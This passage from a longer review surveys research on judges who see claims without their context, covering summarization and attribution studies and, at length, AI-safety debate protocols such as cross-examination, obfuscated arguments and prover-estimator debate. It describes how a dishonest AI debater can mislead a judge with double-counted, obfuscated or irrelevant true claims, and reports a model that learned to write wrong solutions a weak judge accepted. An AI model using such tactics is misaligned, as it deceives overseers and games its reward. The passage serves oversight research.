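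To study the failures, Ought used a more lenient cut-off, which accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could respond only with quotations, so they could not explain that the argument had skipped a step.

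Other errors came from quotations that meant something different in the full review. If *S* is a false claim, *q* a quotation and *t* the whole review, the pattern was

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1$$

For example, one claim was that a film featured high-school activists. A supporting quotation called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents", but the reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. The judges reasoned sensibly from what they had but lacked the deciding fact, like the December exception in the coat example. Here, though, the second expert had read the whole review and was trying to supply that fact. The expert could quote only about 200 characters, while the clues were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000.

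The procedure rejected 12 true claims, six of which rested on ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, a reviewer may show over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Mistakes by the experts, who had read the whole review, contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, like the contractors in George and Stuhlmüller's study, whose agreement on unsupported claims was only 38%.

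### Summaries of books that the labelers had not read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels, although it could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left.

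The training relied on labelers, people who wrote sample summaries and chose between the model's attempts. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which above the lowest level was a string of summaries. This saved time, because labelers needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, but only about two and a half minutes to read a passage and a minute and a half to compare two summaries of it.

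To reduce context loss, each call also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. A call on pages 5 and 6 might include summaries of pages 1 to 4. Supplying the earlier text itself worked less well because the model had too little room for it.

For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and just over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's summaries were much worse on average, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir didn't mention his presidency. The model's summaries also scored lower than its work on any of the separate tasks, because errors built up from level to level.

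Wu and colleagues trace some errors to missing context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that it was a marriage proposal. A labeler who had read only that passage would have had little reason to object.

Earlier summaries can't prevent every such error. In a mystery, a detail may become important only in a later chapter, so an earlier summary may leave it out. A character's resentment may build through hints that are each too small to include in a chapter summary. Wu and colleagues also found that labelers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Consulting the book might have helped, but the procedure didn't allow it.

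Models can now read a whole novel in one call, so they no longer need to summarize it from fragments. A person checking the summary still needs 12 hours to read the book.

### Text that raters could not interpret

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) reports how often generated text makes sense without its source. Trained annotators first read the text alone, or with the preceding conversation if there was one, and said whether they could understand all of it. If they could, they read the source and judged whether it supported the text. Five annotators rated each item, and the majority decided its final rating.

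| Text | Shown with it at first | Uninterpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions, from models trained for the task and given the source | Preceding conversation | 1–2 |
| One-sentence descriptions of tables, from models | Nothing | 9–21 |
| One-sentence descriptions of tables, from the dataset | Nothing | 16 |
| News summaries, from models | Nothing | 10 |
| News summaries, from journalists' highlights | Nothing | 14 |

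A typical failure was a fluent sentence giving a population of 798 at the 2010 census without naming the place. The datasets' own reference texts had similar failure rates, so bad writing by models can't be the whole explanation. The rows cover different kinds of text, so the low figure for conversations doesn't measure how much the context helped.

Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because people who can see it may overlook gaps that the source fills. Someone who extracts a claim with the document open will therefore find it hard to judge whether the claim can be understood on its own.

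Some missing context is easy to overlook even when the source is hidden. "George Harrison was 25 years old" seems complete, but it doesn't show when this was true. Two of the researchers rated 50 news summaries, and the annotators agreed with them on interpretability only 60% of the time, no better than chance by the paper's measure, compared with 86% on whether the source supported the summary. The annotators were usually more lenient. Metropolitansky and Larson also consider it subjective whether a claim stands alone, and they describe a case in which the missing context became apparent only after fact-checking.

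People can judge a claim well from very little if somebody has chosen the right evidence for them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators labeled 1,913 claims using the question, the full response and possible evidence. All three agreed that a claim was unclear in only 20 cases. Two more people then labeled 50 of the claims using only the claim and the passage that had settled it. Their verdicts on whether the claim was true matched each other and the original in 94% of cases. But somebody still had to find that passage, and verifying the claims from scratch had cost about $7.50 each.

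### How added context changes verdicts

Research on online abuse measures the effect of context more directly. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) reviews two earlier experiments with opposite results. In one, 5% of the labels on 250 Wikipedia comments changed when annotators also saw the post title and the previous comment, mostly from nontoxic to toxic. In the other, annotators considered 18% of 8,000 tweets abusive without the preceding messages and 10% with them.

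In a larger experiment in *Toxicity Detection* (2020), annotators also found more toxicity with context. They rated 0.6% of 10,000 comments as toxic when they saw each comment alone, and 1.5% of another 10,000 when they also saw the discussion title and the comment it replied to. Such totals show only the net effect of changes in both directions. The fall from 18% to 10% means at least 8 in every 100 tweets changed label, and more did if context also made some tweets look worse.

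"Tomorrow, they will answer for it" is much more menacing after "They took everything from me." Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, show which sentences depend most on their surroundings. They trained two otherwise identical models to detect grievances in Facebook posts, one with the target sentence alone and one with the whole post, and compared both with human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, average precision was 0.13 higher with the whole post for quoted speech, for implied grievances and for meanings completed in another sentence, but only 0.06 higher for sentences that condemned something.

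Context can also make raters more consistent. *Context Does Matter* (2024) reports that crowd workers agreed more about how useful a system's reply was when they saw more of the conversation. In *Why They Link* (2026), both returning and new annotators saw a sample of the surrounding thread when they labeled posts, and the researchers conclude that this made the labels more accurate. But raters may agree because the same context has misled them all.

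Labels can also change for reasons other than context. In *VISTA* (2025), new annotators disagreed with a dataset's original labels in 26.4% of dialogue turns, mainly because the original annotators had often failed to distinguish unverifiable opinions from factually correct statements. In fewer cases, the earlier dialogue made it possible to verify a statement that had seemed unverifiable.

### Where people and models differ

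Both people and models fill gaps from background knowledge. Some of Rashkin and colleagues' annotators accepted that a document about "mayer" was about the musician John Mayer, though the researchers thought the document left this open. GPT-3 sometimes filled gaps in ways that contradicted the text. When Wu and colleagues gave it a version of *Harry Potter* in which Voldemort had another name, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Models have usually read far more than any one person, so they can fill more gaps, rightly or wrongly.

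Neither people nor models reliably notice when information is missing. Ought's judges overlooked absent evidence, and the 2023 model answered a question about "those kinds of pests" without knowing which kinds. The experiments used different material, so they don't show whether people or models are worse at this. Asking people how sure they are can help. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators agreed less on claims where at least one of them had reported uncertainty, so a second review could start with those claims.

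Whether a person or model can ask for missing text depends more on the procedure than on which of them is answering. Ought's judges had no access to the review. In the isolated calls of 2023, the model could reply "Unknown", and a subagent can often open a file.

People and models differ more clearly in how long they take. With practice, Rashkin and colleagues' annotators took an average of 73 seconds to rate a conversational answer and 264 seconds to rate a news summary. VeriScore, the automatic checker, makes about 60 calls and searches in around 100 seconds. Leaving out context therefore saves a person much more time than it saves a model.

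People are also harder to isolate because they remember earlier items. Ought had so few participants that many judged several steps of the same argument. It asked them whether this had influenced them and discarded the judgments of those who said yes. Wu and colleagues' labelers often worked through a book's opening passages in one sitting, so they had seen more of the story than the model. The researchers later listed this among their mistakes.

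Even unrelated items can affect how a person rates the next one. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several very subjective texts, they tended to rate the next text as less subjective than they otherwise would have. A model that rates each text in a new call doesn't see the earlier texts.

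## What judges see in debate protocols and experiments

In the theory of debate, two debaters narrow a large question to one leaf claim, and the judge decides only that claim. In most experiments, though, the judge reads the whole debate and then chooses an answer. The results therefore show how much a debate can make up for a passage the judge hasn't read or a subject the judge doesn't know. They are only indirect evidence about a judge who sees a leaf claim alone.

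### How a debate narrows

Irving and colleagues explain debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

The debaters follow one line through the tree of possible arguments instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The judge trusts that each debater picked the strongest reply available. If the judge had stopped after Bob's first turn, they might have chosen Bali without remembering the passport, and a turn later they would have rejected Bali without knowing about the faster service. The debate therefore continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's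 mind. The judge learns missing facts one at a time, if a debater knows them and gains by mentioning them.

Some questions narrow to a claim that needs no context. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can check whether that number is prime without reading the earlier text.

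Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters played optimally and had unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They present the result as an analogy and leave open whether debate works with people.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the general structure. Each claim has *q* subclaims, and both sides agree in advance on a simple rule for combining the answers. The rule might be that a claim is true if all its subclaims are true, or if most published papers support it. After *d* levels there are *q<sup>d</sup>* leaf claims, each of which a person could settle with one answer. With four subclaims per claim and six levels, there are 4,096 leaf claims, so the point of a debate is to avoid checking most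 of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work as the fewest bits of a debate the judge must read to decide correctly, and finds that very few can be enough.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of such rules with human debaters and judges, mostly on tricky physics problems. One debater always argued for a wrong answer and, in free-form debates, could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak parts of the argument. The researchers then required each debater to support an answer with subclaims. The opponent objected to some of them, and one disputed subclaim became the subject of the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate, though the judge could look back at earlier rounds for context.

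A dishonest debater could mislead the judge with subclaims that were all true, because the honest debater had no false claim to attack. Each round therefore includes an extra question about which answer the round's claims favor. If the debate narrows to that question, the judge decides whether the claims support the conclusion. Checkers that handle one claim at a time usually lack this step.

### Questioning copies of a debater

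A subclaim taken out of an argument loses the text that fixed the meaning of its words, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose the debater argues that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The subclaims are that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater can defend the first by listing 2, 3 and 5, and the second by listing 5 and 7. A judge who sees only the subclaim that the opponent disputes can't detect that the debater has counted 5 twice.

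Ambiguous phrases were a repeated problem in the physics debates. In a problem about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, and a step in the argument could be right with one meaning and wrong with the other. Explaining the ambiguity to the judge could take more text than the debaters were allowed.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no record of which subclaim is now in dispute, so it can't tell which meaning would help. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second subclaim is false and the opponent disputes it. If it answers that both ranges include 5, the opponent disputes the step that adds the two counts. If several copies give different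 answers, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate so far, asking whether a statement is true, and putting the answer back into the main debate. Cross-examination is in effect an isolated call, and it works because a debater who doesn't know the state of the debate can't adapt to it. The judge gains context, since a quoted answer settles what the ambiguous words meant. Decontextualization has a similar aim, but somebody other than the person who made the claim usually rewrites it. In cross-examination, the debater who made the claim has to fix its meaning before knowing which meaning will win.

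Because nobody can save a copy of a human debater, Barnes and Christiano's debaters went back and replayed part of the debate when an answer surprised the opponent. Another option was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. The researchers also deliberately isolated a "question-definer", who told the debaters what the physics problem meant and saw their questions about its wording but not the debate.

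### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater knows which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number has smaller factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. The honest debater can't reliably find out which one without factoring the number, which is far too hard.

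A recipe from formal logic produces such arguments for any false claim *F*. The dishonest debater chooses a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues for two subclaims, "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second subclaim is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. The debater can split each subclaim again in a similar way, so that after *d* rounds there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> leaf claims and exactly one of them is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every turn will reach it with probability

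$$P(\text{reaching the false leaf}) = 2^{-d}$$

After ten rounds, the chance that the debate ends at a false leaf claim is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, it ends at a true one, the judge correctly accepts it, and the wrong answer wins.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust arguments like the one about RSA-2048. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

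Context loss and obfuscated arguments can both produce a record in which the judge approved a leaf claim but the conclusion is wrong. In context loss, some text elsewhere in the task would have changed the judge's verdict on that claim. In an obfuscated argument, the false step is elsewhere, and the verdict would still be right if the judge read every document and the whole debate. Sending the judge more text about the chosen leaf can't fix this, although checking all 1,024 leaves would. Having a judge with the full source decide the same leaf claim again can show which of the two happened.

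The honest debater may rightly distrust an argument because of long experience with similar problems, but have no way to explain the intuition to the judge. This is a borderline case of context loss, because the judge lacks useful information that nobody could have copied into the prompt.

Honest arguments can be fragile too. Barnes and Christiano drew the trees for two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the leaves, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points (roughly 100% versus 96%). A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. If each of 30 independent steps is 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 74%. A judge who is slightly unsure what a word refers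 to is unlikely to be 99% confident.

### Prover-estimator debate

One way around obfuscation is to stop narrowing the dispute in stages. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version in which a prover makes a claim about every small step of a computation and a cross-examiner can dispute any of these claims. The verifier then decides the disputed claim. But the prover has to write out the complete argument, however long it is.

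*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the debate to one subclaim at a time but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, alone and in combination, and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong and must state whether it is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim.

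Rewards in the early rounds depend on whether Alice correctly predicts inconsistencies between Bob's estimates. Human judgment enters only in the last round, where Alice's reward is

$$r_0 = a\,(h - \hat{p})$$

Here *p̂* is Bob's probability for the leaf claim, and *h* is 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 if not. Alice sets *a* to 1 if she thinks Bob's probability is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if she thinks it is about right. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Suppose Bob gives 0.9 and Alice says this is too high. She gains 0.9 if the judge rejects the claim and loses 0.1 if the judge accepts it.

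Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still predict that the whole argument fails. Alice can't pick out a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on several assumptions. The problem must split into questions that human judgment can settle, and she must be able to answer every question that comes up. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion. If the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most *ε*, then

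$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some modest number *ρ*. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Somebody would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable studies to change that, which gives *ρ* = 4. A 1% chance of error in each study can then change the conclusion with a probability of at most 4%. In an argument that needs every one of its 30 steps, *ρ* is 30, and the same 1% could overturn it up to 30% of the time.

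If the only available arguments are unstable, Alice loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of that kind. Three additional authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of their main theorem.

The reward for honesty may also be small. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/*ρ<sup>d+1</sup>*, where *d* is the number of levels. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 5, that minimum is 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. A reward that small would be a weak training signal. An early attempt to train language models with the protocol on long reading questions failed, and the researchers didn't think small scale was the only reason.

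The judge decides one leaf claim from the evidence that the claim refers to. Alice supplies this evidence in calls with no other debate context, so she can't tailor it to the dispute. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main example, two AI systems debate a large change to a program, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library the live system uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

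In the theorem, the judge is an oracle whose answer to a leaf claim is correct by definition, so the theorem doesn't cover context loss at the leaf. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which examines what developers would have to show before relying on debate training, describes one way this loss could matter. A debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, and judges who see only leaf claims might not notice. Cross-examination prevents this but prover-estimator debate doesn't, though the sketch expresses the hope that a later protocol will combine the two.

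### What judges read in the newest experiments

A judge can have a complete mathematics problem and still be unable to tell whether a solution is right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training, the judge read the problem and the solution. In debate training, it also read a critique by the model that wrote the solution, this time acting as the opponent. The judge did not see that model's private reasoning in either case.

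Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when its rewards came from a program that checked its answers against the correct ones. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors faster, but an extra round in which it replied to the critique made up for this.

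The judge favored long critiques, so a critic with no length limit won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues regard the limits as a compromise, since a critic sometimes needs more space to explain a subtle error.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges who lacked knowledge of the subject chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by about 16 points, but a single adviser who argued for one answer left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance (*p*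 = 0.068).

One variation tested whether a debate helps with a related claim that the debaters never discussed. For example, judges who had read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had to decide whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper concludes that the benefit carries over, but the *p*-value was 1.0, so the data don't support that conclusion.

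In other recent work, the judge also sees more than a leaf claim. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge always receives the problem and the proposed answer, and in debate it also receives the critic's position or argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the critic's job as directing the judge to one part of a large task, so that the judge can reject the whole after finding a local error. That should work when one error is enough to make the answer wrong, but it is less useful when the fault lies in how the parts fit together.

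A critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that, when models haven't been trained for debate, the method helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Judges who had not read the story

Several experiments between 2022 and 2024 used questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts. Only the debaters had the text, so the debate was the judge's main source of evidence. This setup imitates overseeing an expert who knows more than the overseer.

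*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the accuracy of human judges in early experiments by Parrish and colleagues. In the paper's own experiments, people debated in free text, quoted from the story and answered the judge's questions. Judges were more accurate with these debates than with a single adviser, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't show the same advantage.

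*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in the single-adviser sessions to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. The adviser knew the whole story and caused the context loss deliberately. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote what the other side left out. The opponent can also explain why a quotation matters, which the second expert in Ought's film-review experiment could not do.

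The largest published gains come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which two language models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story.

| Judge | No debate (% correct) | After a debate (% correct) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker language models | 48 | 76 | 28 |
| People | 60 | 88 | 28 |

Without a debate, the models did no better than chance at choosing between two options. Debate closed 70% of the gap between unaided and perfect scores for people, and 54% for models. Both still made errors, so a debate between two well-informed parties didn't fully replace the story, though even readers of the full text would make some mistakes.

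Hiding a passage doesn't impair the judge's reasoning, so these results may not apply when the judge has all the text but can't follow it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and compared debate with advice from a single adviser and with the judges answering alone. When the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat answering alone. This fits the idea that debate helped in the story experiments largely by giving the judge missing evidence. The 2026 training results complicate that explanation, because the critic helped even though the judge had the whole problem from the start.

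Irving and colleagues noted that debate works only if the debaters can't lie about the evidence they reveal. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later used debates about COVID-19 and climate change, and its instructions required debaters to link to the source of each quotation.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) includes a small experiment that came closest to testing a judge with almost no context. The judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, and they could reveal only real ones. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels, and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. A few pixels were usually enough when opponents who had seen the whole image chose them. But unlike a pixel, which means the same thing to anyone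 who knows its position, a quotation can change meaning without the sentences around it.

A stronger judge may not be able to compensate for a missing source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested this without a debate, by having language models look for errors in text based on source documents. In one test, a judge without the source article wrongly flagged 80% of the correct sentences, and its balanced accuracy was 56.5%. With the article, it wrongly flagged 31%, and its balanced accuracy rose to 76.9%. On a separate set of 1,100 claims, balanced accuracy varied by at most 2.2 points among judges of different strengths that did not have the source.

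## What the results predict for human and AI judges of a single claim

No published experiment seems to have tested judges who see only the leaf claim of a debate, but the earlier results support five predictions about them. The second and third are fairly safe, because a judge can't use information that nobody supplied. The others depend on how well judges resist persuasion and distraction, which varies between judges and may improve with stronger models.

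| | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiding the debaters' rhetoric but keeping the evidence helps more than hiding both | Judges who see the bare claim are as accurate as judges who also see the evidence |
| 2 | Leaf judges miss errors that lie between claims | Verdicts on single claims, once combined, expose as many misleading arguments as judges who read all the claims |
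| 3 | Accuracy falls most when a condition, definition or exception is elsewhere in the argument | Hiding the argument costs just as much accuracy on self-contained claims |
| 4 | An opponent who can add context recovers part of the loss, if the judge can tell relevant additions from distracting ones | The additions help no more than random passages from the same source, or help judges who can't tell the difference just as much |
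| 5 | A dishonest debater does more harm than a cooperative decomposer | The same judges make as many mistakes on a helpful model's claims as on claims from a model that is trying to mislead them |

### The coat example as a debate

Two AI systems debate whether the shop should refund the coat. The one arguing for refusal makes three true subclaims: the customer returned the coat after 40 days, the policy page gives a limit of 30 days, and 40 is more than 30. The opponent has read the whole page and knows about the December rule, but in this version it can only dispute one of the subclaims. Whichever it picks, the judge correctly approves the subclaim, so the side arguing for refusal wins even though it is wrong.

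The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that no other rule covers this coat. If the second subclaim had been "the limit for this coat is 30 days", the opponent could have disputed it, and a judge with the policy page would have rejected it. A dishonest debater therefore does better to report what the page contains than to claim how it applies to this purchase.

Now suppose the opponent may quote one sentence and quotes the December rule. The quotation doesn't help if the judge still has to answer "Does 40 days exceed a 30-day limit?", because the answer is still yes. The judge has to answer instead whether the three subclaims show that the customer returned the coat too late. A judge who gets that question, the quotation and the purchase date can decide for the customer.

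The other debater can also quote an exception. Suppose the page bars returns of sale items, and the debater quotes that rule without claiming that the coat was on sale. The quotation is accurate but irrelevant, because the customer paid full price. A judge who doesn't know the price now has one exception that supports the return and one that rules it out.

### Hiding the rhetoric but keeping the evidence

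When two debaters defend opposing answers, at least one is arguing for something false. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much style alone can help a debater. Each of 369 people read an AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, greater length or an early framing of the case. They rewrote the side with the right suspect as often as the side with the wrong one. Verdicts shifted toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

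Ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect than Liu and colleagues measured, because they kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, and the longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason. Losing the evidence can have a larger effect. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an AI judge's balanced accuracy was about 20 points lower without the source article.

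*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest test with people. Judges had 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Some had only the story, some also had short quotations that writers had picked for each answer, and some had the story, the quotations and the writers' arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments brought no measurable further benefit. On about half the questions, the three groups were right 68.0%, 73.3% and 71.7% of the time, respectively. The group with quotations but no arguments also did best on the rest.

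But hiding the arguments doesn't remove all persuasion, because choosing what to quote is also a way to persuade. Even without arguments, each additional quotation made judges 2.8 points more likely to pick the answer it supported. Arguments can also contain something the judge needs, such as the reason a quotation matters. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026) found signs that AI judges respond to the content of legal arguments as well as their style, though the effects were small. If judges did better with the full debate than with the evidence alone, hiding the arguments would be a mistake, even if judges did worse still when the evidence was hidden too.

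### Errors between claims

The second prediction is nearly true by definition. If every leaf claim is true, a perfect leaf judge approves them all, even if together they make a misleading argument. This is why the fact-by-fact checker that Zheng and colleagues tested did no better than chance on true events retold in a misleading order.

Reading all the claims together helps, but not reliably. When GPT-4o mini read whole summaries, it scored 68.8 if the retelling misordered 80% to 90% of the pairs of events, and 58.6 if it misordered only 5% to 15% (50 is chance). The method with a separate check on the order scored 57.9 on these subtler versions.

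The links can also fail without any intent to mislead. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, with larger models deciding the leaf claims. In their sample debate, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the leaf claim had no direct connection to the first subclaim. A judge who decides that leaf claim correctly still learns nothing about the original answer. More capable models would probably stay closer to the question.

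In Barnes and Christiano's version of debate, the debate can narrow to whether the claims support the conclusion. That could address this problem, but whoever decides the question has to read several claims at once, so judging one claim is still not enough. Fixing the combination rule in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the refund would still be refused under a rule such as "Refuse the refund if all three subclaims are true."

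### Conditions that are elsewhere in the argument

Missing context is most dangerous when a claim seems complete without it. Examples are the December rule, which is an exception, and the definition that "the iceberg's displacement" needed in the physics debates. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, reports a similar pattern. Models given a claim and limited context could often infer how readers would understand a message and what its author intended, but they were considerably less reliable at identifying how it misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information or the original setting.

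Such claims may be too rare to matter much. When Metropolitansky and Larson compared extracted claims with versions that had their context restored, the verdict differed for only 11.5%. A knowledgeable judge can also guess some exceptions, such as a longer return period over the holidays. However, the claims in that study came from an AI assistant's ordinary answers. In a debate, the debaters choose which claim reaches the judge, so the share of such claims could be much higher or lower.

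No debate experiment has sorted leaf claims by where their conditions appear and compared the losses. Tests of step-by-step checking mostly use mathematics, so they probably understate the loss in fields with many exceptions, such as law.

### An opponent who can add context

In some experiments where judges couldn't read a story, debaters who had read it made them much more accurate. The judge mainly seems to need material from both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with two advisers who argued for different answers without replying to each other. On harder questions, the AI judge was right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easier questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%, so adding the second adviser brought nearly the whole gain. Similarly, *When does debate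 help a weak judge?* reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. One chance to quote the December rule might therefore be enough.

There is also evidence against this prediction. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments to their earlier design, and people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

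The prediction includes a condition because additions can also do harm. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly and added a true statement that didn't apply to the case, like the rule about sale items. The statement suggested a wrong answer, which the six models then chose 29% of the time on average. One weak model raised that average with a rate of 73%, while the other five ranged from 16% to 26%.

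The blog post *Limited Verification Can Hurt Debate Oversight* comes closest to a direct test. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about invented countries three times. The judge read the whole debate but not the description of the country. It could ask another model whether the description supported individual claims, and it received a separate verdict on each one.

| Checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge (%) | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge (%) |
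|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 23.0 |

When the larger judge had two checks, the dishonest side won about 30 of 318 debates, up from 6 when the judge had none. The dishonest side won none of the 39 debates in which the judge had 20 checks, but 39 debates are too few to show that many checks are better than none.

About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes came from confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting that side more. The larger judge more often received a wrong or misleading "no" about the honest side. For example, it asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no" instead, so a mostly correct claim counted against the honest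 debater because of one unnecessary detail.

These are old models, and a better checker would prevent some of the errors. Still, the judges did worse when they had more information. The 2026 update of *When does debate help a weak judge?* likewise finds that debate helps only if the judge's ability is above some threshold.

### A debater who chooses the claims

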